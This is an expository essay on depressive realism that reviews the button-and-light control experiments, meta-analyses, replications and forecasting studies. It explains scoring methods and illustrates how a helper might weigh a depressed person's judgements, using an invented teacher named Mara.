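Many researchers repeated or adapted the task over the next few decades, with mixed results. Bujold and colleagues combined 16 studies from six countries, published between 1979 and 2015. They measured accuracy as the gap between the control a person reported and the control they had. Depressed participants were more accurate, with an effect size of g = 0.14 (plausible range 0.03 to 0.26). With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen depressed participant would be more accurate than a randomly chosen nondepressed one about 54 times out of 100. In the 1979 experiments alone, the effect was 0.40.

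The results also vary more than chance would explain. Depressed participants were clearly more accurate in five studies and clearly less accurate in one, while the other ten are compatible with no difference. The effects range from 1.10 in a 2009 Spanish study to −0.48 in a 1981 experiment by Abramson, Alloy and a colleague, in which students had 75% control and the depressed ones judged it less accurately.

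Bujold and colleagues report 1,167 participants, which seems to be an undercount. That total is the sum of the group sizes in their table, which lists 56 people for the four 1979 experiments instead of 288. This doesn't change the effect size much, if at all, but the evidence comes from somewhat more people than they report. They left out unpublished studies and five published ones with incomplete data. A standard statistical check for missing studies raised their estimate to 0.20, so they found no sign that researchers had hidden unfavourable results, though such checks are unreliable when studies differ this much.

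The amount of real control made a difference to the result:

| Real control | Comparisons | Effect size (positive means depressed people were more accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62 | 0.22 |
| 20% or 25% | 9 | 0.32 |
| 40% to 60% | 54 | 0.13 |
| 75% or 100% | 7 | −0.30 |

The top and bottom rows matter most. Depressed people did better when there was no control to detect, and seem to have done worse when control was nearly complete. The bottom row includes only seven comparisons, and its effect, taken alone, could be due to chance, but that effect differs reliably from the effect in each of the other rows.

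Bujold and colleagues warn that all these figures are relative, so depressed people may also overestimate their control, only by less. Moore (2012) found this pattern across a much wider range of judgements. Bujold and colleagues also report that the severity of depression made no difference, but their evidence for this is weak. They compared studies that counted people as depressed from 10 points upwards with studies that started at 9 points, and a one-point difference in the cutoff can't show whether severely depressed people judge differently.

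Depressed participants probably have a small advantage in some versions of this task. Three groups of researchers accept roughly this but deny that depressed people perceive their control more accurately.

### Pressing less often

One explanation is that depressed people press the button less. Consider a student who is eager to find out whether the button works, or who simply likes seeing the light. They press on 36 of the 40 trials, and the light comes on 75% of the time either way:

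| | Light | No light | Chance of the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed (36 trials) | 27 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Did not press (4 trials) | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

ΔP is 0, and a perfect reasoner with these counts would conclude that the button does nothing. But only the four trials in the bottom row show how often the light comes on without a press. If the light had come on in only two of those four, its chance without a press would have looked like 0.5, and the student would have seemed to have 25% control. If the light comes on at random with a 0.75 chance on each trial, it will come on in two or fewer of four trials about 26% of the time. A student who pressed on half the trials would have 20 in each row, and their estimate of ΔP would typically be off by about 0.14 instead of 0.23.

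The eager student also sees the light follow a press 27 times, while the student who presses half the time sees this 15 times. People weigh such coincidences heavily. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* describes a well-established finding that people give higher control ratings when the light comes on often than when it comes on rarely, although ΔP is zero in both cases. Psychologists call this the outcome density effect, or the illusion of control.

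Blanco, Matute and Vadillo argue in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* (2012) that low mood leads to better ratings because people in a low mood are less active and press less, which weakens their illusion of control. *Illusions of causality*, a later review, offers the same account as a complement to older explanations, starting from the observation that depression reduces a person's ability to initiate actions. On this view, depressed people happen to collect better evidence for one particular question, rather than reasoning better about the evidence.

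A passive student can also be right by luck. Someone who presses only 4 times in 40 has as poor a basis for comparing pressing with not pressing as someone who presses 36 times. But the person who presses 4 times sees the light follow a press only about three times, so they will probably give the button a low rating, which is correct if the button does nothing. If the button worked well, pressing so rarely would leave them with little evidence of it.

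This is hard to accept as the whole explanation for two reasons. First, participants usually choose how often to press, so believing the button works could lead them to press more. An experimenter can settle this only by fixing how often people press. Second, in some studies participants only watch two external events, such as an alarm and a door opening, and judge how far one predicts the other. Everybody then sees the same evidence. If activity were the only cause, depressed people should have no advantage in these tasks. Bujold and colleagues found an advantage of 0.27, compared with 0.14 in tasks about control, though the two figures don't differ reliably and only 22 comparisons used prediction.

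### The gaps between trials

Msetfi and colleagues (2005) varied the frequency of the light and the length of the gaps between trials, which the 1979 experimenters had not counted as part of the task. According to the summary in *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning*, the original effect appeared only when the gaps were long and the light was frequent. With short gaps or a less frequent light, nondepressed participants did not overestimate their control.

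The reason may be that nondepressed people treat the gaps as evidence. During a gap nobody can press the button and the light never comes on, so each gap adds time with no press and no light. Suppose a student presses on 20 of the 40 trials and sees 15 lights after a press and 15 without one. Within the trials, ΔP is 0. A gap of 15 seconds is as long as five trials, so a student who counts the gaps adds about 200 periods with no press and no light. The chance of the light without a press falls to 15 in 220, or 0.07, and ΔP rises to 0.68. If the light had come on in only a quarter of the trials, the chances would be 5 in 20 with a press and 5 in 220 without, and ΔP would be about 0.23. This reproduces the pattern Msetfi and colleagues found, although nobody supposes that students count this literally.

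*Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* concludes that the nondepressed participants were correct to report control under these conditions. On this account, the depressed participants failed to use some of the information.

That conclusion depends on whether the gaps should count. An experimenter can reasonably argue that they shouldn't, because a student who cannot press during a gap learns nothing about what a press would have done then. But people do count such periods in ordinary life. Someone who wants to know whether a doorbell works takes into account that it stays silent for hours when nobody touches it. Neither approach is obviously mistaken, so the "accurate" answer in these experiments depends partly on which seconds the experimenters chose to include.

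In three further experiments in 2007, members of the same group found that nondepressed students who had no control rated their control higher when the gaps were longer, but not when the whole procedure took longer. Depressed students' ratings did not change in either case. The depressed students also seemed less sensitive to differences in real control, which does not fit well with the claim that they see their control more clearly. The researchers concluded that their results leave no objective sense in which the effect is "realism."

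However, Bujold and colleagues found no relationship across studies between gap length and the size of the depressed group's advantage. They add that few studies varied the gaps, so they could easily have missed a relationship.

### A reluctance to give high ratings

Lorraine Allan, Shepard Siegel and Samuel Hannah suggested in 2007 that researchers treat control ratings like judgements about faint sounds. Whether someone reports hearing a tone depends partly on how well they can hear and partly on how sure they need to be before saying yes, so two people with equally good hearing can give different answers. Similarly, a depressed person may notice the relationship between the button and the light as well as anyone else, but need more evidence before giving a high rating.

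Caution of this kind would look like accuracy whenever the true answer is low. As an invented example, suppose a typical student rates their control at 35% when they have none and at 70% when they have 75%. A more cautious student perceives the same things but gives ratings 20 points lower. The cautious student's answer is closer to the truth when they have no control (15%) but much further from it when they have 75% control (50%).

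Unlike "realism", this explanation therefore predicts that depressed people will lose their advantage and underestimate their control when they have a lot of it. The bottom row of Bujold and colleagues' figures and the 1981 experiment with 75% control both fit this prediction.

A general reluctance among depressed people to give high ratings would not produce two of the 1979 results. Depressed students in the first experiment had up to 75% control and rated it accurately, and in the fourth experiment nondepressed students gave ratings that were too low. This explanation might better fit people who are more severely depressed than those students were.

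*Dysphoric Mood States are Related to Sensitivity to Temporal Changes in Contingency* points out that a spoken or written rating may be a poor objective measure of what someone understands about causes, and proposes measuring behaviour instead, as researchers do with animals. A student can press the button in a way that shows they know how it works and still understate their control when asked. Alloy and Abramson had included a behavioural task for a similar reason, but the result that made their paper famous came from the ratings.

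### Patients with a diagnosis

Helpers usually have to think about people in a depressive episode, and the evidence on them supports depressive realism less strongly. In *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010), researchers gave patients with major depression a version of the control task. The patients underestimated their control when they had some, though when they had none, they sometimes appeared more accurate than people without depression.

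The researchers then examined how both groups arrived at their ratings. The right way to judge control is to compare how often the light comes on with and without a press. Patients were no more likely than the other group to do this, and each group seemed to rely on a different crude shortcut. The patients looked accurate in the no-control condition largely because they had "applied the wrong heuristic to less accurate information". For instance, someone might wrongly judge control by how often they remember the light coming on, and also remember it coming on less often than it did. Together, the two mistakes would produce a suitably low rating.

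This result agrees with the caution that Allan and colleagues described, at least for the ratings. Patients judged negatively throughout, and their judgments were correct only where the true value was as low as possible.

An earlier test with patients had a similar result. In a 1990 dissertation, Cobbs compared 24 depressed hospital patients with people who were not depressed, and the patients were no more accurate in judging their control. Both groups overestimated their control when it was low and underestimated it when it was high, and both seemed to judge it mainly by how often the light came on.

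Cobbs compared these results with the earlier ones from students and suggested that mildly depressed people might be the most accurate, with both healthy people and patients doing worse. That would explain why studies of students and studies of patients can disagree, but the suggestion is based on separate studies that differed in more than severity. Testing it would take a single study that gave the same task to people ranging from no symptoms to severe illness.

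### The 2022 study

*Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) reports the most careful recent test. Don Moore, who studies overconfidence at the University of California, Berkeley, said he had believed in depressive realism before the results came in. The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their plan before they collected data, so they could not choose whichever analysis gave the most interesting answer.

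The researchers recruited 246 workers from an online job platform (248 according to a university press release reprinted in Disabled World's *Depressive Realism*) and a second sample of 134 students. Participants filled in questionnaires on depression, anxiety and other aspects of mental health, so the researchers could study the full range of symptoms without dividing people at a cutoff.

Participants then did a 40-round version of the button task in one of three conditions. Two conditions, the same as in Alloy and Abramson's second experiment, gave them no control over the light, which came on in a quarter of the rounds in one and three quarters in the other. In the third, participants had some control.

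The main change from 1979 was that participants rated their control throughout the task as well as at the end. A single final rating depends on what someone remembers of the previous 40 rounds, so selective memory could distort it. Ratings during the task show what people believed at the time. If the two kinds of rating had differed in people with more symptoms, that would have suggested that memory caused the effect.

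The study also measured overconfidence by having participants take an intelligence test and estimate their own scores. Depressive realism predicts that people with more symptoms will overrate themselves less.

Dev and colleagues found no evidence that people with more depressive symptoms had a weaker illusion of control or were less overconfident. Among the students, symptoms made little difference to how much control people thought they had. Among the online workers, people with more symptoms overestimated their control more, the opposite of the 1979 result. The researchers thought anxiety might explain this better than depression, and Moore said it deserved further study. HealthDay reports that depression had no effect on the intelligence-test estimates either.

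The study was soon disputed. Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* quotes a defender of the original research who objected that Dev and colleagues had repeated only the second of the four experiments, the one with the least robust findings. She also said they had misdescribed the hypothesis, since realism appears only under certain conditions, and that calling depressed people more accurate in general is "too broad and general a statement". InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* also reports disagreement over whether the study counts as a direct replication.

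The first objection has some merit. In Bujold and colleagues' figures, depressed people's advantage was larger when participants wanted the light to come on (0.27) than when nothing depended on it (0.14), although the difference could be chance. The money conditions of the third experiment might have been a better test. But a frequent light that nobody controls is still the standard setting for depressive realism, and Bujold and colleagues found a clear advantage in tasks with zero control. The effect would be much less interesting if it disappeared there.

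If the second objection is right and depressed people are more accurate only in a few arrangements of buttons and lights, the finding gives a helper no reason to trust a depressed person's judgement in general.

### How much the null result can show

Dev and colleagues' samples were large for this field but small for an effect of 0.14. An effect that size is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.07 between depression and accuracy, and a study would need around 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They had 380, divided between three conditions. Detecting an effect as large as the 1979 one, a correlation of about 0.2, would take only about 200 people, so the full sample should have revealed it if it held in all the conditions. The study is therefore good evidence against the 1979 effect at its original size. It doesn't rule out the much weaker effect in the meta-analysis, although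 the reversed result among the online workers doesn't support it.

Having someone else in the room may also matter. Most of the older experiments did, and Bujold and colleagues found that depressed people's advantage was 0.22 in those conditions and −0.05 when participants were alone. The difference between the two conditions just misses statistical significance, but three individual studies that tested it found the same thing. *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a review of the replications on the forum LessWrong, also discusses the observer effect and the narrow conditions under which depressive realism appears. People working at home on their own computers were presumably unobserved, so we would expect little or no difference there based on the older results.

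A defender of depressive realism could use this to explain away the null result among the online workers, but doing so would weaken the theory. If healthy people overrate their control mainly when someone is watching, the difference between them and depressed people may come from how they want to appear. Depressed people would then be less concerned to impress an experimenter, which has little to do with seeing the world accurately.

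The study by Dev and colleagues shows very little directly about clinical depression, because it measured symptoms in workers and students, and most people in such samples are not in a depressive episode. The same is true of the students in the 1979 study, so the comparison between the two is fair. The evidence on patients comes from studies like the one from 2010, and it suggests that depression distorts people's judgments of control when they do have some. Neither the 1979 finding nor the failure to replicate it refutes that evidence.

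### From the light to a person's worth

In Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, Moore connects the task to everyday uncertainty about how much control we have over careers, health and friendships. Some of a depressed person's beliefs are about this kind of control. Mara might say that her revision classes make no difference to her pupils, which is a claim about ΔP. If 15 of the 20 pupils who attended passed the exam, and 2 of the 5 who didn't attend passed, ΔP is 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35.

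In the laboratory, this number would be enough to answer the question, because the experimenter decides what the light does. In a school, keener pupils may be more likely to come to revision classes, and they might have passed anyway. If every pupil attends, Mara can't see how pupils do without the classes, just as a student who presses the button on all 40 trials can't see what the light does without a press. A helper should therefore be slow to call her estimate wrong, and equally slow to call it realistic because she is depressed.

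The experiments bear most directly on hopelessness, which, in the theory that Abramson and Alloy later helped to write, includes what amounts to a rating of zero control. People who tend to give low ratings will be right when they have no control, and a depressed person facing an incurable illness in the family may judge this better than relatives who think that enough effort will cure it. But if Mara believes that seeing a doctor could not change how she feels, she is probably wrong, and the 2010 patients also underestimated their control when they had some.

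A light is also a poor stand-in for the subjects that depressed people judge most harshly. Participants have no prior beliefs about a green light, whereas depressed people tend to arrive at the laboratory with a low opinion of themselves. An arbitrary button is also unlikely to activate one of Beck's schemas. Someone could therefore judge her control over the light perfectly and still be badly wrong about whether her colleagues like her.

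"I am worthless" is even further from what the experiments tested. It has no ΔP, because it isn't a claim that one thing changes the chance of another. Mara may reason that she has no influence on her pupils and is therefore worth nothing. The experiments have some bearing on her belief about her influence, but none on whether having little influence makes her worth little.

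## Checking depressed forecasts and self-ratings against outcomes

Once next month is over, Mara can check her forecast that nothing good will happen in it. Psychologists have compared several hundred people's forecasts about their own lives with what happened next, and people's ratings of their own performance with their real scores. These forecasts and ratings are much closer to what a depressed person worries about than a green light is, but checking them requires deciding what counts as accurate.

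### Scoring a forecast

Psychologists score a forecast by treating the outcome as 100% if the event happens and 0% if it doesn't. The *signed error* is the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 70% is either 30 points too low or 70 points too high. A single outcome can't show whether that forecast was right. A person's *bias* is their average signed error over many events. A bias above zero means optimism about pleasant events and pessimism about unpleasant ones.

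Errors in opposite directions cancel out in that average, so researchers also measure the size of each error regardless of its sign. They can also test *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

Suppose three of Mara's colleagues each forecast the same ten pleasant events for next month, and five of the events happen:

| | Chance given to the five that happened | Chance given to the five that didn't | Bias | Average size of error | Average squared error |
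|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 90% | 40% | +15 points | 25 points | 0.085 |
| Owen | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50 points | 0.250 |
| Priya | 60% | 10% | −15 points | 25 points | 0.085 |

Nadia is an optimist and Priya is a pessimist, but they are equally accurate. Owen has no bias but is the worst forecaster of the three, because he can't tell likely events from unlikely ones.

The last column shows why this can happen. If *p* is the forecast as a fraction and *o* is the outcome (1 or 0), then

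average of (p − o)² = (average of (p − o))² + variance of (p − o)

The first term on the right is the squared bias, and the second is the variance of the errors across events. Nadia's score is 0.0225 + 0.0625 = 0.085, and Owen's is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. A depressed person who lacked other people's optimism would have a smaller first term but could easily have a larger second one. If their total score were higher, they would be less accurate than other people despite being less biased.

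A helper can correct a consistent bias by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Subtracting 15 points from each of Nadia's forecasts and adding 15 to each of Priya's gives both of them 75% and 25%, and improves both scores to 0.0625. No such adjustment helps Owen. If Mara is like Priya, a helper can raise all her forecasts and still rely on her sense of which events are more likely, but if she is like Owen, the helper needs another source of information.

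Self-ratings can be checked in the same way. If Mara thinks that 10 of her 25 pupils reached the expected grade, and the records show that 14 did, her signed error is −4 pupils. On a test, discrimination means being more confident in one's right answers than in one's wrong ones. Some studies find no difference in this ability between depressed and healthy people, while others find that it gets better or worse as symptoms rise. Measuring it reliably takes hundreds of trials per person.

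Chance also limits what one person's forecasts can show. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 20 independent events in a month a 50% chance, she expects ten to happen. But in about one month in four, either seven or fewer or thirteen or more will happen, making her look biased by at least 15 points. A single month therefore can't show whether someone is a pessimist unless their forecasts are far off. Researchers get around this by averaging over many people, which a helper with one friend can't do. Mara's forecast that "nothing good will happen" is easier to test because it is so extreme that one pleasant event refutes it.

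### Forecasts for the month ahead

Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis (2006), in *Depressive symptoms are associated with unrealistic negative predictions of future life events*, used internet announcements to recruit 153 people whose depressive symptoms ranged widely in severity. Each person estimated the chance that each of 40 events would happen to them over the next 30 days, and afterward reported which ones had.

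People with high symptom levels were pessimistic on average. People with low levels were somewhat optimistic, though this could have been chance, and people with mild symptoms had no systematic bias. People with more symptoms also forecast undesirable events less precisely, so those with the most symptoms were not simply shifting accurate forecasts downwards as Priya does.

The result for mild symptoms could arise without anyone having special insight, though it seems to support depressive realism and resembles Cobbs's suggestion that mildly depressed people judge best. If bias moves steadily from optimism to pessimism as symptoms increase, it must pass through zero somewhere, and the people at that point will look unbiased. Owen has no bias either. To show that mildly depressed people see the future more clearly, a study would have to find that their errors are smaller.

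*Moderators of the Relationship between Cognitive Bias and Depressive Symptoms* (2007), an Ohio State University study, repeated the design and again found that people with more symptoms were less optimistic or more pessimistic about events in their lives.

Almost twenty years later, Joseph Maffly-Kipp, Daniel Strunk, Robert Zhou and Jay Fournier published a much larger study in *Behaviour Research and Therapy*, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*. Strunk also led the 2006 study, so this is not an independent check of it. The researchers recruited 372 adults online whose symptoms were either very low or highly elevated. Participants estimated the chance that each of 40 common events would happen to them in the coming month. Half of the events were positive, such as taking a leisure trip, and half were negative, such as having a headache. Participants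 also reported which of the events had happened in the past month. They completed the survey three times, a month apart, so the researchers could check two rounds of forecasts.

People with high levels of depressive symptoms underestimated how often positive events would happen, while people with low levels overestimated it. The high-symptom group also forecast negative events less accurately, but their errors were not consistently pessimistic. The researchers chose people from the two extremes, which made the difference between the groups easier to see, but their study can't show how people with mild symptoms would have done.

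Participants reported their own outcomes. Depressed people recall bad experiences more readily, so they may have forgotten some of the good things that happened to them, which would have made their low forecasts look more accurate than they were. Self-fulfilling forecasts would have had the same effect. The researchers still found that depressed participants' forecasts were too pessimistic.

Maffly-Kipp and colleagues also found that people with high levels of depressive symptoms experienced fewer desirable events, so some of their lower expectations were correct. Their expectations were pessimistic only to the extent that they were lower than what happened. An accurate forecast of Mara's next month would probably be less cheerful than one for a healthy colleague.

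Mara might also forecast her feelings, saying that she will feel nothing even if good things happen. In a study of such forecasts, 325 people predicted a month ahead how they would feel over the three days surrounding Valentine's Day, and later reported how they did feel. Dysphoric people predicted stronger negative reactions than they reported. This finding is about symptoms in general, and it doesn't rule out that someone in a severe episode who predicts a joyless visit will be right.

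There is less evidence about forecasts that don't concern the forecaster. *Moderately more than you wanted to know* describes a study, apparently about sport, in which depressed people predicted unusual results more often than other people did, so their forecasts strayed further from the base rates. The reviewer counts this against depressive realism on impersonal questions, but suspects the result may be specific to sport.

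### Hope that reverses

The 2026 study surveyed participants three times, so it also recorded how they revised their forecasts after seeing what happened. People with high symptoms were more likely than others to change their forecasts of positive events in response to outcomes. They readily raised their estimate for the next month after a pleasant event occurred, but many had lowered it again by the third survey. Their revisions to forecasts of negative events tended to last.

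This differs from most of the laboratory work on belief updating, where people with more symptoms updated their beliefs slightly less after good news. Those experiments usually gave participants a statistic or a test score, whereas the good news in this study was something that had happened to them. Experience may change depressed people's beliefs at first, but the change may not last.

Dolan suggests that depressed people may give too much weight to their own negative thoughts and discard positive evidence too quickly. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern could be that they react strongly to the latest outcome, whether good or bad. Suppose two people each estimate a 20% chance of being invited to dinner in a given month. After each month, one moves her estimate halfway towards the outcome, and the other moves a tenth of the way. If an invitation comes in the first month and none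 comes in the second, the first person's estimate goes from 20% to 60% and then to 30%, while the second person's goes to 28% and then to about 25%. The first person's hope seems to collapse, but she moved her estimate halfway towards the outcome both times.

If that were the full explanation, depressed people's forecasts of negative events should have reversed too, and they didn't. But negative events such as headaches may have recurred more regularly for the depressed group, giving them less reason to reverse their forecasts. Settling this would require comparing people for whom the same event did and did not recur.

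Maffly-Kipp told Dolan that this volatility could contribute to "cycles of hope and disappointment in depression". It also makes a depressed person's latest forecast a poor guide to what they believe in general. After a friend visits in March, Mara may say in April that things may be looking up, then say the opposite in May. A helper who models her on whatever she said last will keep changing their picture of her. A count of what happened over several months will give them both something steadier to work with.

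### Pooling the studies

Besides checking forecasts, researchers have tested depressed people's accuracy by having participants judge their control over lights, estimate their scores, guess what others thought of them and identify emotions. Two large meta-analyses of such results reach different conclusions about whether depressed or non-depressed people are more accurate.

The first, by Michael Moore and David Fresco (2012), covers 75 studies and 7,305 people. It found a small effect in favour of depressive realism, d = −0.07, where the minus sign means that depressed people were less positively biased. Michael Moore is a different person from Don Moore, who helped to run the 2022 replication.

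Moore and Fresco also compared each group's judgements with reality. On average, depressed and dysphoric people's judgements were too positive (d = 0.14), but less so than everyone else's (d = 0.29). This is hard to reconcile with the two forecasting studies, which found pessimism specifically in people with high symptoms. The results may differ because Moore and Fresco's average covers many tasks and many people with mild symptoms.

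Their effect also depended on how the studies measured reality. It was −0.03, almost nothing, in studies with an objective standard such as a test score, and −0.15 in studies without one. Researchers without an objective standard have to use a substitute, such as other people's opinions of the participant. Suppose someone rates her own social skills at 5 out of 10 and an observer also rates them at 5. She may be accurate, or the observer may be as harsh as she is. If observers tend to rate people lower than people rate themselves, anyone who rates themselves low will look realistic.

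How researchers identified depression made a similar difference. The effect towards realism was 0.16 when they used questionnaires and 0.04 when they used structured interviews. So in both comparisons, the support for realism comes mostly from studies with weaker methods.

Averaging can also hide errors. Whitton, Larson and Hauser (2008) compared depressive realism, Beck's theory and self-verification theory, which involves bias in both directions, as accounts of how people rate their own social competence. If some depressed people overrate themselves and others underrate themselves, their errors can cancel, making the group look accurate on average even if few of its members are. Detecting this requires measuring the size of each person's error regardless of its direction.

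The second meta-analysis is much larger. In *Depression and accuracy of judgment*, Yeung, Lam and Chan (2026) combined 130 articles covering 151 samples and 33,043 people. They found a weak effect in the other direction (g = 0.09). People with more depressive mood were slightly less accurate, which they call depressive distortion.

Yeung and colleagues also found that realism was more likely when people judged control or contingency, when the task needed complex analysis, and when people judged themselves. Distortion was more likely in severe clinical depression, in simple tasks, in tasks that weren't about oneself, and when people had to interpret ambiguous social information.

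That list gives some support to both sides. It agrees with the small advantage that Bujold and colleagues found in the button task, and with the weaker results for patients. But it doesn't show that depressed people can be trusted about themselves. Whether they will take a trip next month is also a question about themselves, and people with high symptom levels got such questions wrong in both forecasting studies. "About oneself" covers everything from a rating of control over a light to an opinion of one's whole life, so an average over the category may not apply to the judgement a helper is worried about.

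They also found distortion more often in studies that did not mention depressive realism. This could be because people who set out to study realism choose tasks in which it is known to appear, such as the green light task, while people studying something else, such as how patients read faces, choose other tasks. Researchers with the hypothesis in mind may also have been more inclined to analyse or describe their results in its favour. Either way, the answer one gets from this literature depends partly on whose studies one reads.

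### The press release

Hodar Lam's university gave the public a more favourable account of this meta-analysis than the paper does, in a press release titled Lingnan University's *joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment*. Yeung and colleagues begin their results with the overall distortion effect. The press release omits that effect, starting with the tasks on which people in a depressive mood did better and then turning to their difficulties in understanding others.

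The press release also overstated the evidence from the button task. In its account, healthy people believed they could control a random light, while people in a depressive mood "understood that they had absolutely no control". Bujold and colleagues found only a small advantage on such tasks, measured against other people's errors.

In one of the other tasks the press release describes, participants in a depressive mood were better at deciding who was lying in videos of people talking. In another, they were worse at judging people's emotional states from audio or video clips. The university says this is because detecting lies takes complex analysis, while the second task is about understanding other people. But deciding whether a stranger is lying is also a way of understanding another person, so the boundary between the two kinds of task is not very clear. A helper would struggle to say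 which kind Mara is doing when she decides that a colleague only pretends to like her.

According to Lingnan University's press release, only people with severe symptoms, not mild or moderate ones, were less accurate at judging others. Lam also says that a passing low mood is fundamentally different from clinical depression. He advises people to show empathy first when someone is in distress, rather than tell them to think positively, because "their perceptions could be right". That seems reasonable whether or not depressive realism is true, since anyone's perceptions could be right.

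### What 0.09 means for one person

Suppose the errors of depressed people and of everyone else both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the depressed group's average error is larger by *g* standard deviations. If we pick one person at random from each group, the probability that the depressed person has the larger error is

Φ(g / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. The √2 is there because the difference between two randomly chosen people's scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single person's score. For g = 0.09, the formula gives Φ(0.064), or about 52.5%.

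So in 1,000 such pairs, the depressed person would be the less accurate one about 525 times. Moore and Fresco's 0.07, if we read it as a difference in accuracy, would make the depressed person the more accurate one in about 52% of pairs. The two meta-analyses found differences in opposite directions, but both differences are tiny. Knowing only that one of two people is depressed gives a helper almost no reason to believe one over the other.

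Depression has a larger effect on what people say about themselves. In Marwood and colleagues' Fake IQ Test, the depressed group's estimates of their mistakes were 0.81 standard deviations higher. By the same formula, a randomly chosen depressed person would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-depressed person about 72% of the time. Knowing that someone is depressed therefore helps predict a lower opinion of themselves but hardly helps predict their accuracy, because a lower self-estimate is closer to the truth for someone who was overconfident and further from it for someone who was already modest.

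The effect of 0.09 is an average over very different tasks, and an average near zero can contain large effects that cancel. For example, if half of all tasks had a distortion effect of 0.40 and the other half had a realism effect of 0.22, the average would still be 0.09. A helper who knew which kind of task a judgement involved could better estimate its accuracy, since the depressed person would be less accurate than the non-depressed person in 61% of pairs on the first kind. Yeung and colleagues' conditions are a step towards telling the two kinds apart. A severely depressed person who reads hostility into an ambiguous message from a friend meets several of the conditions that favour distortion. For a moderately depressed accountant who thinks she has little influence over her firm's decisions, the conditions weakly favour realism.

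The 0.09 also measures only the size of the error, so even a helper who knew that Mara's estimate of her pupils' progress was wrong couldn't tell from it whether to raise or lower the estimate. The forecasting studies do support raising forecasts of pleasant events made by people with high symptoms. The school's records will show far more about her pupils' progress than her diagnosis does.

### Positive illusions

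Depressive realism implies that healthy people are less accurate than depressed people. The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown developed this side of the idea in *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988). They argued that most healthy people see themselves in an unrealistically positive way, exaggerate how much control they have, and are too optimistic about their future. Many psychologists at the time thought that seeing reality accurately was a mark of mental health, but Taylor and Brown thought that these mild illusions help people to be happy, care about others and work productively. They cited the evidence on depression as part of their case.

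Some of the evidence for illusions came from asking people to compare themselves with others. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked students how likely they were, compared with the average student, to experience various events. On average they rated good events as more likely to happen to them and bad events as less likely. Since a whole group can't have better prospects than its own average, Weinstein concluded that they were unrealistically optimistic.

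Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn challenged this inference in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (2011), arguing that Weinstein's method can make people look optimistic when they aren't. Suppose ten of 100 students have a 50% chance of some illness because of a family condition, and the other 90 have no chance of it. The average chance is 5%, so the 90 are right to say that theirs is below average. On a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely), the 90 might answer −1 and the ten +3, which would make the group's average −0.6. The group would be optimistic by Weinstein's test, though every student answered correctly.

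This objection doesn't apply to studies that compare forecasts with outcomes, because they don't ask anyone to compare themselves with an average. In both forecasting studies, people with low symptoms leaned towards optimism, though in the 2006 study this could have been chance. An experiment on self-ratings provides some further support. Sixty people with varying levels of symptoms did a memory task without feedback, and on average they overestimated how many trials they had got right. The overestimate was smaller in people who had lost more of their capacity for pleasure. Healthy people probably tend to overrate themselves a little, though less than some early studies suggested.

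Randall Colvin and Jack Block argued in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental Health?* (1994) that Taylor and Brown's evidence did not establish that positive illusions improve mental health. A year later, with David Funder, they compared how people described themselves with how friends and trained examiners described them. People who described themselves too favourably tended to have poor social skills and worse psychological adjustment. Part of the disagreement may be about degree, since Taylor and Brown wrote about mild illusions, and a person can flatter themselves without being conceited. Good mood may also cause overrating rather than result from it, in which case someone could lose the illusions without becoming less healthy.

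### The well self as a forecaster

Suppose a helper models Mara as she would be when well, replacing her forecast for next month with the one she would have made a year ago. In an invented example, she expects 14 out of 20 pleasant events in a typical month when she is well, and experiences 12. During the episode she expects 6 and experiences 8.

| | Events she expects | Events that happen |
|---|---|---|
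| Mara when well | 14 | 12 |
| Mara in the episode | 6 | 8 |

Mara's forecasts are off by two events both when she is depressed and when she is well. But if the helper uses the forecast of 14 she makes when well for a month in which she is still depressed, it will be off by six instead of two.

The best estimate in this example is 8, which Mara would not have given either when depressed or when well. A helper could get near it by counting what happened to her in the last few months, since she has been ill long enough to have a record. If she recovers partway through, 8 will be too low, so the helper would need to consider how likely that is. The helper would also need to consider how much the events depend on her choices, because persuading her to accept two invitations would change the number they are forecasting.

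The same applies to her teaching. Mara may have thought before the episode that her pupils did better than her colleagues' pupils. If the records show that they did about the same, she overrated their results then and underrates them now. Adopting her earlier opinion would replace her current error with a more pleasant one.

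## Telling a mistaken belief from a change in what the person cares about

When Mara says "I am worthless," a helper can separate the facts she bases this on from the standard she judges herself by, though they can't check the statement against an outcome as they could a forecast.

### Splitting "I am worthless"

Suppose a friend asks Mara why she thinks she is worthless, and she eventually gives this argument:

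1. My pupils learn less than my colleagues' pupils.
2. My colleagues only put up with me.
3. A teacher like that is worth nothing.
4. So I am worthless.

The school's records are evidence about claim 1, and how her colleagues treat her is evidence about claim 2. Claim 3 is a standard for judging people. People usually leave it unsaid, which can make the conclusion seem to follow from the facts alone.

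Fitzpatrick (2022) analyzes a real argument in this way in *Ethics for the Depressed*. Fitzpatrick, a philosopher who has depression, had urged a depressed friend, S, to try other treatments, and S replied that the problem was the world. In Fitzpatrick's reconstruction, S argues that only a lucky few can achieve what they hope for and that S isn't one of them, so hoping is irrational and S should not hope. Fitzpatrick doubts the premises but grants them, and points out that the last step also requires the premise that people should not hope when hope is irrational. An existentialist of the kind Albert Camus described could accept all of S's facts and still hope, as an expression of freedom.

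S and the existentialist face the same world but respond differently, so Fitzpatrick concludes that something in S must be part of the cause. That is true, but something in the existentialist must also explain the hope. The difference could come from S's depression, or from a temperament and values S had long before it. Splitting the argument shows where two people disagree, but not which of them is right.

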